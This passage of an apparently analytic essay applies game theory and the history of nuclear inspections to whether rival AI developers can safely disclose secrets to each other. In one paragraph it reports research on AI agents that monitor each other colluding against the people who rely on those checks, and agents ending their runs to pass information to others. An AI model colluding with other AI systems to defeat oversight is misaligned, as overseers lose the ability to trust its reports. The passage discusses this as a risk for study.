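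Ikenberry expects this kind of bargain to be easier when the gap in power is large, because the leader can give up some immediate gains for a lasting order and weaker states have more reason to seek protection. This is compatible with the repeated game, where a stronger Alder has less reason for restraint, if the leader expects its advantage to shrink. Suppose Alder does just as well alone today, with a *P* of 3, but expects its *P* to be 1 in every later period. Its threshold is then 0.5 instead of 1. A leader has reason to agree to rules while it can still shape them if it expects others to catch up, but not if it expects its lead to grow. Ikenberry also observed that the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible, so a leader's support for common rules doesn't prove that the rules will restrain it.

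Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, was skeptical that institutions can bind a strong state. His central objection, which Henry Nau quotes in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), is that an institution is either an instrument of strong states, and can bind only weaker ones, or is independent of strong states and lacks the power to bind them. In Schweller's view, America's allies stayed with it after the Cold War because they trusted its intentions. An AI standards body would face the same dilemma if the leading developer funded it or could leave whenever it disliked a ruling.

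Robert Jervis agreed that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules, but he argued that institutions can influence, years earlier, what those leaders want and are able to do. One of his examples is that the British, German and American militaries neglected chemical weapons between the world wars, which made the weapons less attractive to leaders during the Second World War. Similarly, if only outside evaluators handle Birch's files for several years, Alder may never build a team that knows how to exploit them. This offers Birch some protection, but it develops slowly, and Birch needs it from the first disclosure.

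### Signals that an exploiter would not send

Birch may not know whether Alder wants to exploit it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that costly gestures can build trust if trustworthy players will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In his model, a benign player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner, as in a trust dilemma. A hostile player prefers to exploit, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows only its own type. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with these payoffs:

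| | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2 | 1 |
| **The player exploits its partner** | 1 | 2 |
| **Neither cooperates** | 0 | 0 |
| **The partner exploits the player** | −1 | −1 |

The two players play twice. Payoffs in the first round are multiplied by *α*, so a small *α* means that the first round has lower stakes. The other player is benign with probability *t*. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round loses *α* whatever its partner does, but gets a chance *t* of gaining 2 in the second round by exploiting a trusting partner. It won't pretend to be benign if *α* is above 2*t*.

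A benign player who cooperates gains *α* if its partner is also benign, which has probability *t*, and loses *α* if its partner is hostile. If *t* is below one half, cooperating loses (1 − 2*t*)*α* on average but gives the player a chance *t* of getting 2 later. The risk is worth taking if *α* is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

When *t* is one third and *α* is between about 0.67 and 2, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so cooperation proves that a player is benign. Yoder and Haynes report Kydd's conclusion that suitable stakes exist however little the players trust each other. This is also true with these payoffs, but when *t* is one tenth, *α* must be between 0.2 and 0.25, so players who distrust each other deeply would have to choose the stakes very precisely.

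Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, doubt that such signals work in practice. They argue that a gesture is usually either so risky that even benign states won't make it or so safe that hostile ones will make it too. Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small amounts of money. Benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals when first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, so cooperation was a more reliable sign of benign intent when more was at stake. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when first-round stakes had been intermediate, as the model predicts.

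But the students cooperated much less often than predicted. When the chance of meeting a benign partner was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes, including stakes at which the model predicts they would always succeed. Executives have more experience than students and far more at stake, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on one well-chosen gesture when trust is low.

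To reassure Birch, Alder has to make a sacrifice that it would be unwilling to make if it planned to exploit Birch. Publishing a method that Birch lacks the chips to use proves little, because Alder gives up little by doing so. Letting Birch study a useful method before asking for anything in return is more convincing. Even then, Birch learns only what Alder prefers under present conditions, and Fearon's commitment problem can arise when motives are fully known.

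Learning more about a rival can also end cooperation. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him.

### When openness does not need restraint

A leader may be able to open up with less risk than a laggard, so its openness doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can safely follow. If Birch lacks the computing power to use Alder's methods quickly, exploiting Alder might gain it only 3.5 instead of 5, and its threshold would fall from 0.4 to about 0.14. Alder can then open up first with little risk. Birch is still in danger if it opens up in return, because Alder can use what it learns at full scale. Alder can also leave the arrangement more easily because of its independence.

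A shared danger can remove the need for restraint. As with the choice to race, Alder has no immediate reason to exploit Birch's method if it believes doing so carries a high enough risk of disaster (40% with the payoffs above). Some information also offers little to exploit. If Birch warns Alder of a flaw that affects both their systems, Alder benefits most by fixing its own. Alder could still use the warning to frighten Birch's customers, so Birch may want the warning to stay confidential. But Birch's willingness to share warnings should depend much less on Alder's restraint than its willingness to share methods does.

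The weaker side may also have leverage. Schelling argued that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining, and gave the example of a government that receives foreign aid because it can't collect its own taxes. Alder has more to lose from a breakdown if Birch would then cut its safety testing to keep up, endangering both companies. If this lowers Alder's *P* from 2.5 to 1, its threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Birch's openness still depends on Alder's restraint, but Alder now has a stronger reason to show restraint.

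Finally, Birch may prefer ambiguity even if it trusts Alder. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia refused to compromise partly because it underestimated Japan's army. Fearon argues that Japan might have got a settlement by proving its strength, but that explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Birch would face a similar problem if it had a promising idea. Alder could keep a promise not to copy the idea and still redirect its own research once it knew the approach worked.

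## Can disclosure be made conditional on the other side's conduct?

Birch can't rely on Alder's promise if Alder can reconsider it after learning Birch's secret. The promise would be more reliable if Alder had to commit to its conduct in advance, in a form that Birch could read before revealing anything. Game theorists have worked out what happens when players can do this, starting with players represented by computer programs.

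### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had each player submit a program instead of choosing a move. A program is a list of instructions, but it is also a text that another program can read, so each player's program can look at the other's before it acts. (Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.)

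Suppose Alder and Birch play the prisoner's dilemma once. They get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. Both submit this program:

> If the other program's text is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.

The texts match, so both hold back and get 10. If Alder submits anything else, Birch's program races and Alder gets at most 1. The same is true for Birch, so neither gains by switching. This is a program equilibrium, and it produces cooperation in a game where players who choose their moves directly would both race. It requires only a computer that runs the programs exactly as the players submitted them, without repeated play or a court.

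The method also works if only Alder is tempted to race, because Alder can no longer race against a patient Birch. But strength still matters, since Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other did its worst. No program can hold Alder to 10 if Alder could be sure of 11 in an open race. The sustainable outcomes can also be very unequal. For example, the agreed program could have Birch always hold back while Alder races with 90% probability. Alder would then get 11.8 on average and Birch 1, which is no more than Birch would get from a race.

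Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call this kind of equilibrium "very brittle". If one of Birch's engineers adds a blank line, the texts differ and both sides race, even though the programs would otherwise do the same thing. Alder and Birch therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Racing unconditionally also remains an equilibrium.

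*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a sturdier program, which responds to what the other program does rather than how it is worded. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs the other program to see what it does against it, then does the same. Without the 1% chance, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. A program that always races gets only 1.11 on average against this one, compared with 10 for cooperating.

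### Commitments that depend on other commitments

People also use conditional commitments without software. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a shop that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor. But if two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. AI developers could make the same mistake. If Alder and Birch each pledged to publish one more test result than the other, they couldn't both keep their pledges. If each instead pledged to match the other, they could keep their pledges by publishing everything or nothing.

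Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the action that results. Alder could pledge to publish its results if Birch has signed the same pledge. Alder can check whether Birch has signed without first working out what Birch will do.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce in which each spouse can choose whether to hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive toward everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does, and if both hire one, they cooperate. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of such voluntary commitments, two players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone.

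Such an outcome may harm people outside the game. Kalai and colleagues note that promises to match competitors' prices can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. If two AI developers each promise to hold back a model for as long as the other does, customers may likewise be worse off under an agreement that the companies describe as a safety measure.

### Revealing a weakness to a partner that can't exploit it

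In these models, the players commit to actions but have no secrets to disclose. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds private information that each player can prove but not falsify. Each player's commitment device now determines both whether the player reveals this information and which action the player takes, based on the other side's device.

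In the equilibrium they construct for two players, each device follows the same rule. If the other side has submitted the agreed device, it reveals the information and carries out the agreed action. Otherwise it reveals nothing and carries out a punishment. Let *s* be Alder's private information and *b* Birch's. An agreement that gives Alder an average payoff of *x*(*s*) can hold in equilibrium if, for every possible *s*,

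*x*(*s*) ≥ the maximum over *a* of E[*u*(*s*, *b*, *a*, *τ*(*b*))],

and the same condition holds for Birch. Here *u* is Alder's payoff, *a* is any action Alder might take, and *τ*(*b*) is Birch's punishment, which can depend on what Birch knows. E means the average over everything *b* might be. The right-hand side is the most Alder can get when Birch punishes it and keeps its secret. If Alder submits a different device, that is exactly the situation it will be in, so it has nothing to gain. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that no other agreements can hold.

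An earlier theorem by Forges did not include verifiable disclosure, so it had to exclude agreements under which a player would gain by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can include these agreements because a player that submits the agreed device reveals the truth.

They illustrate this with two countries that are close to war over territory; the numbers here are made up. The territory is worth 100, and a war would cost each country 10. The weaker country has a 20% chance of winning if its army is poor and a 40% chance if it is good, so war is worth 10 or 30 to it. The stronger country is 90% sure that the army is poor. It offers 10, because that gives it 86 on average, while a safe offer of 30 would leave it with 70. If the army is good, the weaker country refuses and they fight, which leaves the stronger country with 50 and the weaker one with 30.

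The weaker country could prevent this war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point. If the stronger country made a surprise attack there, it would gain 5 and the weaker country would lose 15. Without inspectors, the stronger country doesn't risk an attack, because it would lose 10 if it chose the wrong place. After an inspection, it would raise its offer to 30 and then attack the weak point, leaving the weaker country with 15. The weaker country therefore prefers war to inspection.

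With conditional disclosure, the weaker country admits inspectors only if the stronger country's device commits it to offering 40 and leaving the weak point alone. The stronger country then gets 60 and the weaker country 40, which is 10 more for each than they would get from war. The stronger country has to bind itself before it learns anything. Birch might want this arrangement if its safety records would prove that it is careful but also reveal a flaw in its computer security.

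DiGiovanni and Clifton built a version of their devices from programs like Oesterheld's, which recognize any partner that discloses and keeps to the deal. Because the programs have a small chance, *ε*, of cooperating outright, a party can gain by deviating, but by at most *ū* × ((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1), where *ū* is the highest payoff in the game. For an *ε* of 1%, that is about 2% of *ū*.

Conditional disclosure faces two practical obstacles. A player may show one program and act on another, and a program's text may give away the player's secrets before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that players could keep their secrets in a separate part of the code. Alternatively, AI agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only their decisions. If a copy tried to send out information that another agent's device had refused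 to disclose, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, also consider it impractical to reveal source code. In their design, each agent proposes its next action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. The agents don't have to read each other's code, but something outside them has to enforce the proposals, which the environment does in the simulations. Companies could use a contract that takes effect once every party has signed, with a court to enforce it.

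### When programs see each other only in part

Alder and Birch would never show each other everything. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that receive only probabilities about which program they are facing. A program cooperates if the probability that it is facing a program it would cooperate with meets or exceeds a threshold. They call this threshold the program's caution.

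Duclaux and colleagues tested eight simple programs, varying how much of the uncertainty about the other program's identity a signal removed. In one series, the signal was based on the programs' behavior. For programs with a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. They also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, and all of them reached full cooperation at 48% or above. A caution of 0.5 lowered the threshold to 14%, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

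These figures depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Companies therefore can't use the percentages to decide how much to disclose. The figures do suggest that several small steps toward openness could achieve nothing before the next one achieves a great deal.

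A more general theorem in the paper shows that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the possible outcomes are the same as if they had shown each other nothing. For example, a tester who sees only a model's answers to test questions can't tell if it behaves differently elsewhere. Similarly, if Alder gives Birch thousands of pages about its safety practices, but they would look the same whether or not Alder was cheating, Birch can't use them to make its cooperation depend on Alder's conduct.

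Duclaux and colleagues were mainly interested in cooperation that people would want to prevent. Developers often plan to have AI agents check each other's work. Each agent may have a reason to report the other, but both may achieve more of their own aims if neither does. Their cooperation is then collusion against the people who rely on the checks, and transparency between the agents makes it easier to sustain. The paper cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to have the same effect in advanced language models, but they tested only small programs. If Alder and Birch let AI agents handle their exchange of secrets, the agents might use the same transparency to keep an agreement of their own.

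### Exchanging secrets simultaneously or through escrow

Companies can already make one disclosure conditional on another. Alder and Birch could each publish a fingerprint of a document and then release the documents themselves at an agreed time. Neither could rewrite its document after reading the other's. But the company due to release second could read the other's document and then refuse to release its own.

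Escrow solves this problem. A neutral party collects both documents, checks them and releases them only when it has both, so Birch never gives up its secret without receiving Alder's. The escrow agent has to be expert enough to notice if Alder has submitted something worthless, and both sides have to trust it with their secrets. Escrow doesn't restrict what Alder does with Birch's information afterwards. For that, they would need something else, such as a deposit that Alder forfeits if it breaks its promise.

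### A secret in ten parts

Without an escrow agent, two developers could exchange their secrets bit by bit. Suppose each has a secret worth 10 to the other and loses 5 by giving it away. If both reveal everything, each gains 5 overall. But in a one-step exchange, each does better by withholding its secret, whatever the other does.

Suppose the two developers exchange their secrets in ten equal parts and stop as soon as one withholds a part. Each part is worth 1 to the receiver, and sending it lowers the sender's payoff by 0.5. A side that cheats in the first round avoids that loss of 0.5 but may miss nine further exchanges, each a net gain of 0.5, for a total of 4.5, so cheating looks like a bad idea.

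No round follows the tenth, so each side saves 0.5 by withholding its last part. Both know this and expect no exchange in the tenth round, so neither has a later exchange to lose by withholding in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. If both sides reason this way, they never begin exchanging.

An uncertain end can prevent this. Suppose Alder and Birch keep making discoveries, and after each exchange there is a 90% chance that they will have another part to trade. They still exchange ten parts on average, but no part is known to be the last. A side that cheats saves 0.5 and gives up future exchanges worth 4.5 on average, so honesty pays in every round. More generally, if a part is worth *v* to the receiver and costs the sender *c*, and the chance of another exchange is *q*, honesty pays when

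*c* ≤ (*v* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ *c*/*v*.

In this example, *q* has to be at least one half. If there can never be more than ten parts, the argument against starting still applies even if the exchange might break off early, because the tenth part would still be the last.

The thresholds differ if the developers are unequal. Suppose Alder can exploit each part so extensively that Birch loses 0.95 by revealing it. Birch then needs a *q* of at least 0.95, so it won't take part at 90%, although Alder would. If Alder could credibly limit how it uses the information, Birch would lose less and the exchange could begin.

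A small outside penalty also helps if each part is smaller than the one before. Suppose a side that cheats loses 0.1, perhaps because other companies hear about it. This is too little to deter cheating on the last of ten equal parts, which saves 0.5. But Alder and Birch could instead use six parts, worth 3.8, 3.2, 1.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Withholding the last part then saves only 0.1, no more than the penalty. In each earlier round, the penalty and the lost gains from later rounds together at least equal what a cheater saves. The developers should therefore exchange the largest part first and the smallest last, although the opposite order might seem more cautious.

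This works only if each part is useful on its own. If nine pages of a method are useless without the tenth, disclosing the tenth amounts to disclosing the whole method. Alder may also be unable to tell whether Birch has left something out. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) studies a similar problem among firms that share information about cyberattacks, where each firm sees only its own imperfect evidence of what the others have shared. It applies a theorem showing that sufficiently patient firms can still cooperate if they tell each other what they have observed.

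Gradual disclosure may also need a binding promise. *Iterated Revelation* (2023) models an expert who knows about possible actions that a decision maker hasn't thought of. The expert will reveal them all, over several rounds, if the decision maker has committed to letting the expert reject new proposals. A single round isn't enough, and neither are several rounds without this commitment. According to the paper, a politician probably couldn't credibly give a scientific adviser such a veto over successive drafts of a law. A leading developer might find it just as hard to credibly promise one to a smaller rival.

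### Why a company is not a readable program

Duclaux and colleagues include company bylaws among the things that can serve as a program, and Cooper and colleagues say that the theory can describe institutions that are transparent to each other. There is some truth in this, since a company can publish a rule, and some developers' safety policies have clauses about what competitors do. But a program's text determines everything it will do, whereas the people who apply a company's rules must use their judgment, for instance about whether a rival's safeguards are good enough to meet a condition. A new chief executive may decide differently under the same rule, and the board may be able to change the rule after Birch has disclosed its secret.

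Birch also can't run a copy of Alder to see how it would react to a disclosure. It can look at Alder's past conduct, but Alder may never have had a secret this valuable to exploit. Alder's AI models are programs, but no one can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, and the weights contain no information about what Alder's managers will tell it to do.

Companies can most closely imitate a program when the condition is simple and a third party acts on it. For example, an escrow agent can release two documents at the same time, and a court can award a fixed sum if Alder releases a model before an agreed date.

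## What happened when unequal states accepted inspection?

Weaker states have let in outside inspectors for more than half a century, and stronger states have sometimes shown restraint in return. These cases are few and each had several causes, but the states involved had real secrets to lose. Most of the inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It calls these checks safeguards.

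### The nuclear powers' voluntary offers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but the treaty doesn't require the five to accept any safeguards.

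In 1967, during negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to the proposed inspections. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, explains that they feared inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries and learn their trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-armed countries worked undisturbed. American officials were unlikely to drop the safeguards, which they considered a "key element" of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

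On December 2, 1967, President Johnson said that the United States wasn't asking other countries to accept safeguards it was unwilling to accept itself. Once the treaty's safeguards applied elsewhere, he said, the country would open "all nuclear activities in the United States" to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, put the number of reactors on offer at more than 80, with only six, all at military sites, left out. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department history credits the two offers with helping to win over the main industrialized countries.

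The formal agreement states what the offer was for. It was meant to show other countries that safeguards wouldn't put them at a commercial disadvantage. It placed no limit on American weapons, and its terms differed greatly from those for everyone else:

| | States without nuclear weapons | The United States |
|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors may see** | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Sites they select from an American list |
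| **Purpose of inspection** | To detect diversion to weapons | To show that safeguards bring no commercial disadvantage |
| **Moving material to military programs** | Not allowed for weapons | Allowed |

The agreement (published online by FAS, an American science-policy organization) lets the United States take a site off the list at any time. It has to tell the IAEA beforehand except in "exceptional circumstances". The United States can also object to individual inspectors. If the two sides can't agree on changes that one of them considers necessary, either may end the agreement on six months' notice.

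The weaker states also had to commit first. West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, but the American inspection agreement took effect only in December 1980. The United States then listed more than 200 sites, and the IAEA selected two reactors and a fuel plant for full inspection. The IAEA replaced these with other sites about every two years until 1988.

It chose so few mainly because of cost. In 1970 and 1971, the governments working out the safeguards realized that the United States and Britain had as many eligible sites as all the non-nuclear states put together. Inspecting all of them would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed concentrating on plants that had advanced designs or faced sensitive international competition. This was a sensible way to meet the original complaint, because the owners of those plants would gain most if only their foreign competitors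 had to admit inspectors.

*LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) adds that the IAEA usually learns little by inspecting one more site in a country that may legally build bombs elsewhere. Inspecting every civilian site would be more useful, because it could show that no civilian material was going to the military. But Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1996 that covering about 875 sites in the five nuclear-weapon states and India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year. The IAEA then needed 8,200 a year for its existing work.

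All five nuclear-weapon states eventually made voluntary safeguards agreements with the IAEA. In 2022, ten sites in these countries were under safeguards or held safeguarded material, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). Only one, a storage site, was in the United States. For 2024, the IAEA could again vouch only for material in "selected facilities" in the five countries.

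Almost all the weaker states kept accepting inspection after it became clear that the strong states' offers to be inspected equally meant little in practice. This suggests that those offers weren't their only reason for opening up. Many still complain, and non-aligned countries were still demanding full safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states in 2023. But Hibbs judges that most non-nuclear states care far more about whether the nuclear powers disarm than about equal inspection. They also had other reasons to stay, such as access to civilian nuclear technology, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally and assurance that their neighbors weren't building bombs. The American offer seems to have mattered most before they joined, when they needed an answer to the charge that the treaty was unfair.

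### Iraq's two audiences

Iraq accepted inspection after losing the Gulf War. In April 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it, in Resolution 687, to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to supervise this, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear program. Sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied.

Iraq hid part of its weapons programs. In the summer of 1991 it also secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present, so it later had trouble proving they were gone. It denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. In August of that year Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons programs, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over many documents.

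UNSCOM relied on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. In early 1999 *The Washington Post* and other American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military and security services. American officials said they had been helping UNSCOM find hidden weapons. Both accounts could be true, because some of the organizations suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so learning how they communicated also revealed something about how to attack him.

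In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq wasn't cooperating and withdrew its inspectors. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days, hitting targets that included Iraqi security organizations. UNSCOM never returned. The public record doesn't establish how far information from inspections guided the bombing, but Iraq could become more suspicious even without proof that it had. Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example of the trade-off between proof and secrecy.

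The United States had also given Iraq little reason to expect restraint if it complied. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that made it American policy to support efforts to remove Saddam Hussein. Iraq could therefore expect that opening up would expose its secrets without bringing it trade or safety.

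Iraq also had to consider Iran, which it had fought from 1980 to 1988. In June 2004, after American troops had captured him, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out. The CIA-led search for Iraq's weapons, which found no stockpiles, also reported in 2004 that he had wanted Iran to remain uncertain. If so, inspection created a problem for him, because a report that cleared Iraq in Washington would also have shown Tehran that Iraq had no chemical weapons to use against an invasion.

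This explanation rests partly on what a prisoner said later, when it suited him to appear a shrewd strategist. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues instead that the regime struggled to decide how much of its past cheating to admit, since each admission might bring punishment rather than relief, and had trouble getting its own officials to obey orders to cooperate. On her account, much of the ambiguity was unintended. Both explanations may be partly right, but only the first attributes Iraq's silence to fear of Iran.

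Inspectors did return in November 2002, under a new UN body, when the United States was threatening to invade. The threat led Iraq to give them much better access than it had under years of sanctions. They found no stockpiles, but the invasion began anyway in March 2003.

### Libya and South Africa

After nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced on December 19, 2003, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American and British experts, the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons all inspected its sites. In January 2004 the United States flew nuclear equipment and documents to Tennessee. It lifted most of its sanctions on Libya that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

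In March 2011, during an uprising in Libya, the United States, France and Britain began bombing the forces of the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, after the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a way to make the country defenseless before invading it. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

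North Korea's account leaves out the uprising, which was the immediate cause of the intervention. Libya was also far from building a bomb in 2003, so it might not have had one by 2011 even if it had continued its program. There is also no good evidence that the intervening countries needed anything they had learned from the inspections. The case is better evidence for the commitment problem. George W. Bush and Tony Blair made the deal, but both had left office by 2011, and their successors faced a situation it didn't cover. Libya hadn't fully kept its side either. After Gaddafi's fall, the new government declared chemical weapons that he had hidden from inspectors.

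South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it disclosed them. It had built six bombs and begun a seventh when F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, decided to end the program. His government dismantled the bombs and destroyed the designs. It joined the NPT in July 1991 but told the IAEA nothing about the weapons. De Klerk revealed them in a speech to parliament on March 24, 1993, and invited the IAEA to inspect any site it liked. Inspectors compared the enrichment plant's production records with the uranium that remained and found no sign that South Africa had kept a bomb.

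By then other countries could learn little that would help them attack South Africa, and no bombs were left for anyone to seize. South Africa also had less to fear, because Cuban troops had left neighboring Angola and the government was negotiating an end to apartheid. Other countries lifted their remaining sanctions, though mostly because of those negotiations. South Africa didn't need anyone to promise restraint before it disclosed the program, because it had already given up what a stronger state might have exploited, and it could do that only because it no longer wanted the weapons.

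### Iran since 2015

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear program and accept extra inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and ended the extra inspections in February 2021. Of these cases, this one most resembles the repeated game in which the weaker side stays open only as long as the stronger side keeps its part of the deal. But Iran withdrew its cooperation in steps over several years and didn't shut inspectors out altogether.

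Israel attacked several of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on June 22 (IAEA, 2026). Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September it told the agency's members that it would cooperate again once its "legitimate security concerns are credibly addressed through new arrangements" (Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026). Britain, France and Germany wanted Iran to move first. They had triggered the return of UN sanctions on August 28, and when the sanctions took effect a month later, they complained that Iran had not let inspectors back into its nuclear sites or accounted for its highly enriched uranium.

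Neither side had given way by the following summer. In June 2026 the three European countries and the United States issued a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), backing the IAEA's efforts to get Iran to apply safeguards. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026) reported that the agency still had no access to some of the most important sites, and that nuclear sites had been attacked again in a war that began on February 28.

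Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because of the attacks, which supports the claim that openness depends on restraint. But a state that wanted to hide its uranium would give the same reason. The attacks also followed years of dispute over a stockpile that the G7 countries believed had no credible civilian use. Iran's secrecy may therefore have been a cause of the attacks as well as a result of them.

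### A leader that shares knowledge instead of promising restraint

The NPT gave weaker states more than the voluntary offers. Its Article IV commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses this exchange as the model for a deal between states that compete over AI. The leader shares some of its knowledge, and in return the laggard stays out of the race for the most dangerous technology.

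In the model, one state starts at least one discovery ahead. In each period, either state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may bring a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. A discovery is worth *α* per period to a state while only it has the discovery, and *α*/2 to each state once both have it. Each advance by the leading state has a small chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains *τ* in every later period and the loser loses *κ*.

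Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard does any research, they race from then on. The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

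In one of the paper's examples, where *α* is 0.9, *τ* is 1 and *κ* is 4, such a deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a lead of three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries.

A leader that withholds one piece of knowledge keeps an extra payoff of 0.45 in every later period. This is worth about 8.5 today, because future payoffs count for 5% less with each period of delay. If the laggard then starts to race, its accidents will reduce the leader's payoff by about 2.7 on average. When the laggard is far behind, accidents are nearly the only risk to the leader, so it stops sharing. When the laggard is close, the leader does better to share, because it also risks losing the race, which would leave it 5 worse off in every later period than winning would. Stafford and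 Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The result depends on the stakes. If *κ* is 1 instead of 4, the leader has too little to fear and won't share, whatever the size of the gap. If small advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up research anyway. If small advances are worth too much compared with the harm from accidents, both developers race regardless of the gap.

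In this model, paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge works. A leader that pays keeps all its discoveries, so its lead grows until it no longer needs to pay. Both sides foresee this, so the deal never starts, just as cooperation breaks down when both sides know which round is the last. If the leader instead makes a single large payment, the laggard can take it and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, and that threat keeps the leader to the agreement.

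The deal doesn't always require inspection. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and the deal still holds if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are likely or very harmful. In another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge on each fixed date. This version is fragile because a leader that is unlucky in its research may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

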